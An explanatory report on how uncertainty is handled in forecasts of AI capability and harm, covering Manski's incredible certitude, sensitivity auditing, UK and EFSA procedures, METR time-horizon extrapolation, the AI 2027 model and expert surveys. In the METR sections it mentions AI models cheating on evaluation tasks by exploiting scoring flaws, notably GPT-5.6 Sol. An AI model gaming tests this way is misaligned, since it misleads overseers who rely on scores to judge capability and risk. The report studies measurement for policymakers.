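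A model can sometimes rely on weaker assumptions with little loss of precision. In an example from Benford and colleagues, assessors judge that a food has less than a 10% chance of containing more than 10 milligrams of a substance per kilogram, and that there is less than a 5% chance that people eat more than 0.2 kilograms of the food a day. Daily intake can exceed 2 milligrams only if at least one of these quantities is above its limit, so the chance that it does is below 15%, however the two quantities are related. Assuming that they are independent would lower the bound only to 14.5%.

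The same assumption, independence, matters far more for the two emergency pumps in the previous section, which each fail one time in a hundred. Without any assumption about how their failures are related, the probability that both fail together could be anywhere from zero to one in a hundred. Assuming independence narrows that range to a single figure, one in 10,000. An analyst who makes this assumption should explain why.

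### Six kinds of incredible certitude

In *Policy analysis with incredible certitude*, Manski (2011) uses "incredible certitude" to mean certainty that the evidence cannot support, and sorts the practices that lead to it into six types. The AI examples in this table are invented.

| Practice | Meaning | How it might look in an AI forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional certitude | Most people accept a prediction as true, though it may not be | Every agency repeats one institute's growth rate as settled fact |
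| Duelling certitudes | Analysts make contradictory predictions from different assumptions | One group says 2029 and another says 2050, both without a range |
| Conflating science and advocacy | An analyst picks assumptions to reach a conclusion chosen in advance | A developer adopts whichever attacker model keeps its product below a threshold |
| Wishful extrapolation | An analyst extends results to new conditions on untenable assumptions | A forecaster treats success on tidy test tasks as success at messy work |
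| Illogical certitude | An analyst makes an error of logic | "Our tests did not find the capability, so the system lacks it" |
| Media overreach | Journalists report an analysis too early or exaggerate it | A newspaper presents one scenario as a prediction |

Duelling certitudes are the easiest of these for a regulator to notice, because the contradiction shows that at least one forecast is wrong. A conventional certitude is harder to notice because no competing forecast contradicts it. Manski's standard example is the budget score for the 2010 health care law. Both parties in Congress accept such scores despite their uncertainty. On the similar task of predicting revenue from tax changes, Manski quotes the economist Alan Auerbach, who says the uncertainty is often so great that an honest analyst could report half the official figure or twice as much.

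### How far the answer moves

In June 2020, three months after Report 9, 22 researchers published a manifesto in *Nature* on the use of models in politics. Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues (2020), in *Five ways to ensure that models serve society*, make five demands of modellers:

- Mind the assumptions: test how uncertain the result is and what it depends on.
- Mind the hubris: do not add complexity for its own sake.
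- Mind the framing: match the model to its purpose, and be open about the interests and values behind it.
- Mind the consequences: remember that a number can crowd out other considerations and create false confidence.
- Mind the unknowns: say what nobody knows, even if that means giving no number.

To meet the first demand, they recommend global sensitivity analysis, in which the modeller varies all the uncertain parts of a model at once, including its equations. Varying one input at a time can miss most of the uncertainty. Suppose criminals attempt ten attacks a year and 1% succeed, which gives an average of one success every ten years. If AI might quadruple both the number of attempts and the success rate, a modeller who changes one input at a time will never see more than a fourfold increase. Changing both gives a sixteenfold increase, to 16 successes every ten years.

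Three of the manifesto's authors ran such an analysis on forecasts of how much land farmers will irrigate. Once they allowed for uncertainty about population growth, the spread of irrigation and the mathematical relation between the two, the estimates varied more than fivefold. By comparison, Imperial College's Report 9 varied a single parameter to test its forecast of 510,000 deaths and got a range of 410,000 to 550,000. Saltelli and colleagues cite that range to show that even a very limited test undermines the two significant digits in "510,000".

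### Detail and robustness

Modellers often respond to criticism by adding whatever the critics say is missing, which Saltelli and colleagues warn can make predictions worse. A model with more parameters may fit past data better, but each new parameter adds uncertainty, and the total can grow until the prediction is useless.

An extreme case is the model that the US Department of Energy used to assess a nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. It had 286 sub-models and thousands of parameters, and regulators wanted it to predict safety over a million years. But the time water needs to seep down to the waste was uncertain by a factor of about a thousand, and detail elsewhere in the model could not make up for that.

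A simple calculation shows how uncertainty accumulates. Suppose that a harm estimate multiplies several quantities, such as the number of would-be attackers, the share who get useful help from AI and the share of those who succeed. For each quantity, experts give a best guess and a 90% interval that runs from a third of that guess to three times as much. If the errors are independent and follow log-normal distributions, the 90% interval for the product of n quantities extends in each direction by a factor of

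3^√n

With two quantities the factor is about 4.7, and with eight it is about 22. If the eight errors move together because the same experts are too optimistic about everything, the factor is 3⁸, or about 6,600.

The eight-step estimate can still look more exact. If the modeller varies only two of the quantities and holds the other six at their best guesses, the model will look more thorough than a two-step one, but its published interval will have the same narrow factor of 4.7.

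Despite the manifesto's warning, detail helps when it breaks a poorly understood quantity into parts that people understand well. If analysts knew each of the eight quantities to within a factor of 1.3, the product would be uncertain by a factor of only 2.1. The reactor analysts of the 1970s hoped for this when they broke accidents down into failures of pumps and valves. Leaving out a step also does not remove ignorance about it. An estimate that skips the share of attackers who get useful help from AI in effect sets that share at 100%. A simpler model is more reliable when it uses something researchers can measure directly. Saltelli and colleagues give the example of HIV, where a simple model based on promiscuity predicted infections better than a complicated one based on how often people had sex.

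Large models are also harder to check. Saltelli told the Open University of Catalonia (UOC, 2020) that some modellers build models so big and slow that nobody can study their properties. CovidSim's 940 parameters caused a similar difficulty for the team that tested it.

### From sensitivity analysis to sensitivity auditing

A sensitivity analysis does not examine the modeller's choice of question. An analyst could test every parameter in a model of job losses from AI without asking why the government wanted that model when the public was more worried about surveillance.

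Saltelli and colleagues proposed sensitivity auditing, a checklist of seven rules for models used in policy, of which sensitivity analysis is only a part. Auditors first check whether someone is using mathematics to impress, for instance by running a large model where a small one would do. They look for unstated assumptions and for signs that someone has understated or exaggerated the uncertainty. They try to find the most sensitive assumptions before critics do. They also press for transparency, check that the calculation addresses the right problem, and explore the whole range of possible assumptions.

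The check for exaggerated uncertainty matters for AI because developers could gain from exaggerating uncertainty as well as from understating it. A company may understate the uncertainty in its safety estimate so that it can release a product, and overstate the uncertainty in a forecast that supports a new rule.

The manifesto's discussion of framing gives examples of what auditors might find. The US Army Corps of Engineers used a model of shoreline erosion called GENESIS to support cost-benefit studies of beach projects. The model could not realistically predict how waves erode a beach or how long added sand would last, and users could easily adjust it to make a project look worthwhile. Saltelli and colleagues also discuss the "value of a statistical life", roughly the cost of averting one death, which can make a political choice look like a technical one. Estimates of AI harm involve similar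 choices. An estimate that counts only deaths gives no weight to fraud or lost privacy, and someone has to decide whether that is acceptable.

Auditing is particularly useful to people who did not build the model. Modellers can test their work in many ways, but users, according to *Unpacking the modelling process via sensitivity auditing*, have few ways to verify that a model is realistic and mostly judge whether it looks plausible and trustworthy. However, the checklist does not define what counts as passing, and auditors' own values can influence their judgment. An auditor who dislikes a developer could dismiss a sound forecast because of who paid for it.

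### Two official procedures

Government bodies have turned similar criteria into working rules. Britain's main guidance is the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), the second edition of a manual first published in 2015 after a Treasury-led review of government models. It divides the work among a commissioner who requests the analysis, an analyst who does it, an assurer who checks it and an approver who signs it off. One person may hold several roles, but nobody may be both analyst and assurer on the same project. The book uses "shall" for requirements and "should" where analysts must comply or explain why they did not.

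EFSA's guidance covers only uncertainty, but it is stricter about it. Benford and colleagues call the guidance "unconditional", meaning it applies to every scientific assessment EFSA makes.

| | AQuA Book | EFSA guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | An independent assurer must check every analysis, in proportion to its importance and complexity | An expert panel usually reviews and adopts the work of a smaller group |
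| Assumptions | The analyst should log each assumption, with its effect, its reliability, the reason for it and who approved it | Assessors must state what they assumed about any uncertainty they could not quantify |
| Uncertainty | The analyst should look for sources of uncertainty when planning the work, then assess their influence on the result | Assessors must report the sources they found and describe their overall effect, using probabilities as far as possible |
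| Limits | The analyst must describe any limits on how people can use the analysis | Assessors must say that the conclusion depends on their assumptions about unquantified uncertainties |
| Urgent work | The analyst may skip some steps, but should disclose any lack of checking | Assessors may judge all the uncertainties in a single step, but may not leave them out |

EFSA requires assessors to describe the cause of each uncertainty they cannot quantify and the part of the assessment it affects, but does not let them call it "minor" or "unlikely to matter". Benford and colleagues reason that anyone who can say an uncertainty is minor knows something about its size, and should therefore include it in the probability. Under this rule, a developer could not give a 2% risk of misuse and add that the untested ways of attacking its safeguards were "not expected to change the result". It would have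 to raise the 2%, widen it to a range, or admit that it did not know how those attacks would affect the result.

In their manifesto, Saltelli and colleagues praise the American epidemiologist Anthony Fauci for telling a politician that "there is no number-answer to your question", while Benford and colleagues think that experts can give a probability for any well-defined question if they have some relevant evidence. In practice, the two positions are closer than they sound. EFSA lets experts give a range of probabilities, but if they cannot rule out any value between 0% and 100%, they must report that the evidence is inconclusive. The EFSA rule seems more useful to a regulator because it distinguishes experts who know a little from those who know nothing. But when a range based on thin evidence is quoted outside the document, readers may mistake it for a measurement.

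Neither procedure fits AI forecasts exactly. The AQuA Book assumes that a commissioner has requested the analysis and can reject it, and it holds government departments responsible for work they order from outsiders. When an AI company files a forecast because the law requires it, no official has agreed the question or the method beforehand. EFSA saves effort by using standard procedures for routine products. For example, toxicologists often apply a factor of 100 to allow for differences between animals and people and among people, without justifying it again for each chemical. AI has no comparable standard factor, so assessors must work out the uncertainty case by case.

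### When the criteria conflict

A modeller who tries to answer all seven questions fully may produce a document that nobody can use. *Dealing with uncertainties in environmental burden of disease assessment* says that a report listing every possible uncertainty will not necessarily lead to informed policy, and suggests that scientists identify the uncertainties that matter most for the decision. If a legislature would pass the same law whether a capability arrived in 2031 or 2033, the modeller can mention that difference briefly. An assumption that would move the date to 2045 belongs on the first page. The full list can go in an appendix, where reviewers can check whether the modeller chose well.

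A review can take so long that the forecast is out of date by the time it is approved. If time horizons double every four to seven months, they grow between threefold and eightfold during a year-long review. The AQuA Book suggests putting a "sunset date" on an analysis, after which nobody should use it without a fresh review. A regulator could accept a quick forecast with wide ranges and an early sunset date while a fuller one is reviewed. This works less well if a decision based on the quick forecast is hard to reverse.

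Reporting a range also conflicts with the wish for a simple answer. When Manski presented early work on ranges in 1988, the econometrician Jerry Hausman told him that clients need a single number. Manski considers three defences of that view. The first is that the public cannot cope with uncertainty, but he finds only weak evidence for this, since people differ widely in how they deal with it. EFSA likewise reports mixed evidence on whether admitting uncertainty reduces public confidence. The second and third are that a single number makes decisions easier and helps people coordinate. Manski accepts that both may hold in limited contexts, but a single number can also make a decision worse if it is wrong. Budget rules are probably one of those contexts. A safety threshold for AI may be another, but the regulator who sets it should still see the range.

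The most serious objection is that strict standards favour inaction. No forecast of advanced AI can fully answer all seven questions, so a company that opposes a rule can always point to an unanswered one and ask for more research. Casper and colleagues give the examples of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which have used this tactic for decades.

In principle, the criteria apply equally to forecasts used to justify waiting. A government that delays a rule because it expects no dangerous capability before 2035 also relies on a forecast, and officials can ask what it assumes and how far the date moves when those assumptions change. Manski argues that recognising uncertainty helps policymakers see the value of diversifying and gathering information, which are both forms of action. Sarma and colleagues add that defence planners prepare for plausible and serious contingencies without first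 agreeing on how likely they are.

In practice, the burden of proof usually falls on whoever proposes a change. An agency that issues a rule has to defend its forecast in public and perhaps in court, while an agency that does nothing seldom has to publish one. If both were held to the same standard, an agency that decided to wait would also have to write down the forecast behind that decision.

The AQuA Book limits the burden of checking mainly through proportionality, which means that an analysis needs more checking when an error would have more serious consequences. This creates a further difficulty for AI, because forecasts of catastrophe need the most review but are also the hardest to test and possibly the most urgent. The book says that nobody should tolerate a high risk of error if they can reduce it, and that if the work has to go ahead anyway, the commissioner should fully understand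 the risk.

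## How a capability trend becomes a date

Many recent capability timelines start from METR's measurements of time horizons. The formula that turns these measurements into a date fits on one line, so a regulator can redo the calculation by hand and see which assumptions matter.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's researchers begin by timing people on tasks. Their January 2026 test suite, Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026), has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. For most tasks, METR paid skilled professionals to work as fast as they could. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long, because four is twice two and half of eight. If there are no usable times, a researcher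 estimates the length.

AI systems then attempt each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails. Staff check suspicious attempts for cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work.

Next, the researchers fit a logistic curve to each AI model's results. In a post on the method's assumptions, METR (2026) gives a formula equivalent to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and β (beta) measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half whatever β is, so h is the 50% time horizon.

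For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR estimated h at about 12 hours. A β of 0.6 roughly reproduces METR's results. With these values, the curve gives an 82% chance of success on a one-hour task and 40% on a 24-hour task. The 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), or about 70 minutes.

A 12-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI system can work alone. AI agents usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean an even chance on every 12-hour task. When GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long and always failed on another third, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

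Finally, the researchers plot the logarithm of each leading AI model's horizon against its release date and draw the best-fitting straight line through the points. Every doubling has the same height on a logarithmic scale, so the slope of the line gives the doubling time.

### From a trend to a date

To extrapolate, an analyst assumes that the line continues:

date = start + doubling time × log2(target / current horizon)

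Suppose a regulator wants to know when AI systems will succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person a working month (167 hours). Starting from 12-hour tasks, the task length must double about 3.8 times (log2(167/12)). METR's January figures give three doubling times, depending on where the trend begins.

| Trend measured since | Doubling time | Time for 3.8 doublings | Date, counting from early February 2026 |
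|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 89 days | 338 days | January 2027 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 498 days | June 2027 |
| 2019 | 196 days | 745 days | February 2028 |

These dates are only an illustration. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake that had made its curves slightly too shallow. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent AI models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. The 12-hour figure includes the correction, but the doubling times do not. A chart by Dror Poleg, which uses METR's results up to April 2026, gives doubling times of 129 days since 2023 and 188 days overall. Using these would move the second and third dates by about a month or less.

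METR also gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023. With those values, the formula gives dates from March to October 2027. The first and last dates in the table both fall outside that range, so the choice of starting year matters more than the statistical error around any one trend.

No statistical rule determines which trend to use. The long trend uses more data but averages over a period in which progress may have sped up. The short one reflects the recent pace but depends on a handful of AI models. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January revision, estimates that horizons now grow tenfold a year, doubling every 110 days. It also predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Developers have been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, in which an AI model learns from scored attempts, and they can't keep multiplying it once it makes up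 a large share of the total.

The trend could also steepen if AI systems speed up AI research. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that METR investigated this at Anthropic for 11 weeks. METR found that scores on the company's internal capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If time horizons also grew 1.9 times as fast, a doubling time of 131 days would shrink to about 69. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, but outsiders can't check that conclusion because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

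The choice of test tasks also affects the date. In January METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and the estimate for an early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, mainly because of the new tasks. In the example above, that brings the date forward from October 2027 to June 2027, although the AI systems had not changed.

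The length of the target task also needs a definition. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, also starts from 12 hours, uses a seven-month doubling time and expects month-long tasks in 2029. The formula gives April 2028 for a working month of 167 hours. It gives 2029 only if a month means 720 hours, counting nights and weekends, and Fox's dates for week-long and year-long tasks are also consistent with counting every hour. METR times people while they work, so 167 hours is the better match. The two definitions differ by 2.1 doublings, or 15 months at Fox's pace.

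### Counting the uncertainty in doublings

The formula lets readers compare very different uncertainties by how far each one moves the date. For example, halving the current horizon adds one doubling, or about four months at 131 days per doubling. This table converts the main uncertainties in the same way.

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on the time horizon | Doublings | Change in the date |
|---|---|---|---|
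| Interval for Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 to 66 hours | 3.7 | 16 months from end to end |
| Interval for Claude Mythos Preview | 8.5 to 55 hours | 2.7 | 12 months from end to end |
| Scoring of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours | More than 4.5 | More than 19 months |
| Correction of March 2026 | Up to 20% lower | Up to 0.3 | Up to 6 weeks |
| Other reasonable curves | Up to 35% lower | Up to 0.6 | Up to 3 months |
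| Private tasks only, Claude Opus 4.6 | 40% lower | 0.7 | 3 months |
| Errors in the task lengths | 0 to 60% lower | 0 to 1.3 | Up to 6 months |
| 80% success instead of 50%, Claude Opus 4.6 | 70 minutes instead of 12 hours | 3.4 | 14 months |

The ranges in the first two rows are wide because METR has few long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 take eight hours or more, and METR has human completion times for only five of those. Researchers can measure an AI model well when it passes some tasks and fails other, harder ones. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so few remained that could show the limit of its ability. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the existing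 tasks.

An analyst who starts from the fitted trend line, rather than from the latest AI model, averages out some of this noise. But averaging does not help with errors that affect all the recent models in the same direction.

METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, ranges from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how the researchers score attempts in which the model cheated. The time horizon would have to double 3.9 times from the low figure to reach a working month, but the high figure is already past that point. Evaluators have to decide whether a cheating attempt shows inability, unwillingness or neither, and running more tests would not settle the question.

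The shape of the curve is a source of structural uncertainty. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the changed results were better than the real ones. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few careless failures on them make the fitted slope shallower, which raises the predicted success rate on long tasks. METR also tested which curves best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. The most accurate one used the same slope for every AI model and put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at a little over eight hours.

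Most of the alternatives METR tried lower the 50% horizon, which makes the date later, but many of them raise the 80% horizon. Accounting for errors in task lengths is one example. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest are therefore likely to have overestimated lengths.

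*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) questions the scale used to measure the trend. Fithian recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes turned out to be hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The trend since 2023 includes that easy range, which may have made progress look faster than it was. But progress has continued beyond that range. METR's estimates rise from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year later, which is about three and a half doublings.

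METR has published most of these caveats itself. In a January 2026 note (METR, 2026), one of the method's main authors wrote that many people overstate the precision of the measurements. In 2025, Marcus had praised the original technical report for its warnings in *The latest AI scaling graph*, but complained that METR's blog and tweets left them out. The press release for the Reactor Safety Study similarly left out the study's error bounds.

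### The November 2026 results

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. The results appeared on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent AI models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

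That allows a rough test of the three trends. Astra came out in September 2026, seven months after Claude Opus 4.6. Starting from 12 hours, the 89-day trend predicts about 62 hours, the 131-day trend about 36 and the 196-day trend about 25. If a working week is 40 hours, the 131-day trend came closest. The test is weak because the new horizon comes from different tasks and "about a week" is imprecise, with its own wide interval. If the horizon was 40 hours in September and grows at the new doubling time, it will reach a working month around April 2027.

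The new tasks also revealed a weakness that the horizon does not measure. METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to decisions such as which research direction to pursue, where success is hard to define or slow to appear.

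### From test tasks to real work

Regulators usually want to know about work outside the test, where the extrapolation is weakest. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and mistakes rarely carry a penalty. Its human testers also lacked background knowledge for each task, so their times are closer to a new employee's than to those of someone who knows the project. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that METR recruited few testers, many of them from its own circle, and concludes that we can learn "almost nothing" from the benchmark about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers.

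Developers now publish better evidence. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often AI agents completed its researchers' real tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

METR's formula can turn these four percentages into time horizons, if each band of tasks stands at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale.

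| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

These values are rough because each curve rests on only two points, and the 80% horizons lie well outside the range of the data. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tests, but it is far shorter, about four doublings below a working week. At the same pace, OpenAI's agents would reach the working month around the spring of 2029, two years later than METR's newest results suggest.

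The 80% horizon hardly grew, which helps explain why people draw opposite conclusions from similar data. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam puts the 80% horizon at 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and at about nine minutes for Google. Extrapolations of METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as high. He concludes that the gap between forecasts and reality is widening.

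METR expected some of this gap. Naam mentions an estimate that an expert who knows the field might finish a test task up to ten times faster than METR's testers. A tenfold difference would account for 3.3 of the roughly five missing doublings at the 80% level. The company data also have flaws. Researchers may give their agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would make the success rate understate progress. OpenAI's figures are still more relevant than METR's to a rule about automated AI research, but METR's tidy tests may be the better guide for a rule about cyberattacks, because an attacker can try many times and see at once whether an attempt worked.

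### The AI 2027 timelines model

*AI 2027* is the best-known forecast built on time horizons. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published it in April 2025. In its scenario, AI systems take over AI research in 2027 and soon far surpass people. The authors' median dates were somewhat later than the scenario's, but most readers remembered the year in the title.

The forecast model behind the scenario estimates when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder", a system that does the coding in AI research as well as the company's best engineer, but much faster and in many copies. It uses two methods. The first extends METR's trend until the horizon is long enough for such a system. The second estimates when AI systems will match experts on a set of machine learning tasks called RE-Bench, then adds time for each remaining gap, such as coping with large codebases or slow feedback.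 In both, progress speeds up as AI systems begin to help with research. The forecasters gave each input a range of values and ran the calculation many times with values drawn at random from those ranges, as in the climate models that Pindyck criticised.

The crucial assumption in the first method concerns the shape of the trend. The authors gave substantial weight to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes D months, all the doublings together, however many there are, take at most

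D + 0.9D + 0.81D + ... = 10D

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after ten times the first doubling time, which is less than four years if the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

The authors' reason was that a person who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year one, whereas going from one minute to two may require several. At some point an AI system might have all the skills needed for tasks of any length. Past data offered little support for this, however. METR found that ordinary exponential growth fitted the AI models released up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, another curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date.

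A physicist who writes as titotal published the most detailed criticism, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, in June 2025. He argued that the superexponential curve had little basis in theory or data and largely determined the answer. A calculation with the values above shows why. It gives the time until AI systems reach the working month from two different starting points.

| Starting time horizon | If every doubling takes 4.5 months | If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
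|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 42 months | 28 months |
| 15 seconds | 69 months | 36 months |

When *AI 2027* appeared, the best AI systems had an 80% horizon of roughly fifteen minutes. If that horizon had been sixty times shorter, the forecast date would have moved back by more than two years under ordinary exponential growth, but by only eight months under superexponential growth. Measurements of current AI can give little support to a forecast that depends so little on them. titotal also found that a graph the group had circulated did not show the curve used in its simulation. He concluded that nobody should base important decisions on the model.

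Eli Lifland, who led the work on the timelines, acknowledged and corrected several of the errors. He defended superexponential growth as a judgement the group had given reasons for, and argued that people have to plan around some view of the future, even if no model of it has been validated. Climate damage modellers made much the same argument. It is a good reason to make a best guess, but a weaker reason to run thousands of simulations, because they can make the guess look like a measurement.

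#### How the forecast has fared

In August 2025 METR put GPT-5's 80% horizon at 25 minutes. tdo (2025) posted the result in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform*, where a commenter replied that the superexponential line in *AI 2027* reached four hours by the end of the year. The commenter called the gap strong evidence against the forecasting model. Another pointed out that the scenario required a score of 85% on SWE-bench, a test of software repairs, by the end of August, when the best AI model scored about 75%.

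Later evidence went against the first comment. According to Naam, Claude Mythos Preview reached an 80% horizon of about four hours in early 2026, only a few months behind the line. But he also calculates that the scenario's curve now overstates the length of real tasks by a factor of more than 100. *AI 2027* has been a fairly good forecast of METR's benchmark but a bad forecast of the real research tasks that Naam examined.

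In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025. It found that progress on the quantitative measures had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. At that speed, a milestone that the scenario places 24 months away would take about 37 months. The 65% figure is rough because the group graded its own work and had to decide how to combine unlike measures. The group could check its predictions only because it had published dates and numbers, unlike the developers who wrote of "the near future".

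In December 2025 the group replaced its two methods with a new forecast model, which simulates how computing power and research effort drive AI progress. The new model put full automation of coding about three years later than the old one, mostly because the group now expected less help from AI systems before that point. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that, after METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic, the group's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, said the intelligence explosion seemed to be coming in 2027 after all. An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which AI systems build ever better AI systems.

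The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz shares much of the group's alarm but puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also suggests, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, that many forecasters were catching up with evidence they should have considered months earlier. Forecasters should revise their dates when they learn something, but a legislature that needs three years to pass a law has reason not to plan around the latest date after two revisions of this size within a year.

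### What a statistical interval covers

METR calculates its intervals with a bootstrap, which treats the test suite as a sample of all the tasks it might have contained. The bootstrap draws task families at random from the suite, some of them more than once, then draws tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks. It then refits the curve, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results shows how much the horizon depends on which tasks were in the suite and on luck in the attempts. The interval therefore includes what METR considers the largest source of uncertainty in the measurement, the choice of tasks.

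The bootstrap draws only from the suite's 228 tasks, so if none of them involves working with colleagues or choosing a research direction, none of the random suites does either. It also uses the same task lengths, type of curve and rule for handling cheating every time. METR points out that most of its alternative curves give horizons inside the existing interval, which is reassuring about each choice on its own. An interval that accounted for all these choices would still be wider, and probably centred on a lower value.

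An interval for a date leaves out more uncertainty, because the date also depends on the trend. The March to October 2027 interval for the working month assumes that the trend since 2023 is the right one and will hold. It does not account for the slowdown that some forecasters expect or the acceleration that METR reports at Anthropic. The estimate from OpenAI's own tasks is spring 2029, a year and a half after the interval ends.

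Simulations such as the one behind *AI 2027* can include some structural uncertainty, because forecasters can assign a probability to each possible shape of the trend. This widens the interval, but the probabilities are judgements, and they aren't visible in the combined result. If half the runs used superexponential growth and half used ordinary growth, the combined median might fall between the two answers, at a date that is unlikely under either assumption. A regulator would learn more from two separate dates, each given with its assumption.

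## Expert probabilities of AI milestones and catastrophes

To estimate when machines will be able to do every job, or how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, forecasters rely on expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining numerical judgements from experts. They use it because they can't get these estimates by extrapolating a trend. The main versions differ in how long experts think about a question, whether they see each other's reasons, and whether anyone later checks their answers.

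### Surveys, tournaments and panels

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys since 2016 of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. In each survey, respondents answer once, on their own.

In a Delphi study, the same people answer questions in several rounds. Between rounds, they read each other's anonymous ratings and arguments and may change their answers. This removes some of the disagreement caused by misreading a question, and anonymity makes it harder to defer to a famous colleague.

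A forecasting tournament lasts weeks or months and usually rewards accuracy. A standing panel asks the same people new questions every month, so some forecasts can be checked while the panel is still running. The Forecasting Research Institute started such a panel in June 2025. According to *Introducing LEAP*, it has more than 300 experts from computer science, industry, economics and policy, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

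The forecasts of experts on this panel differed little by profession. In the first three rounds, 32 of 408 comparisons between professions were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 20. Individual experts differed much more. For example, a quarter of them gave at least an 81% chance that AI will substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the hardest in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter gave 30% or less.

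### One survey, two dates

AI Impacts asks survey respondents about human-level AI in two ways. Some give dates for "high-level machine intelligence", which it defines as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others give dates for "full automation of labor", when people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The table shows the years by which respondents saw a 50% chance of each.

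| Edition | Machines better at every task | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Both definitions concern what machines could do, whether or not any employer uses them, although Sarma and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the time that deployment takes. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the date for occupations should not be later than the date for tasks. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the survey team, who were also puzzled by the gap. Perhaps people think of a list of skills when they read "every task" but of nurses and judges when they read "every occupation".

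Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. Some respondents give the year by which a milestone has a given chance of being reached, and others give the chance that it will be reached by a given year. Sarma and colleagues report that such differences in framing can shift the forecast date by 10 to 15 years, even when the milestone is defined the same way.

AI Impacts released the latest edition of the survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. The researchers answered it in December 2024, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, so the data were 21 months old on publication. If METR's time horizon doubled every 131 days in between, it grew about thirtyfold. Both dates in the table have moved earlier with each edition, so the survey is less reliable as a forecast of any particular year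 than as evidence that researchers expect faster progress than they used to.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that news reports cite researchers' answers about tasks, which give the earlier date, far more often than their answers about occupations. It proposes a single estimate that combines the two. That would prevent selective quotation, but it would also hide how heavily the answers depend on the question's wording, which is the survey's most informative result.

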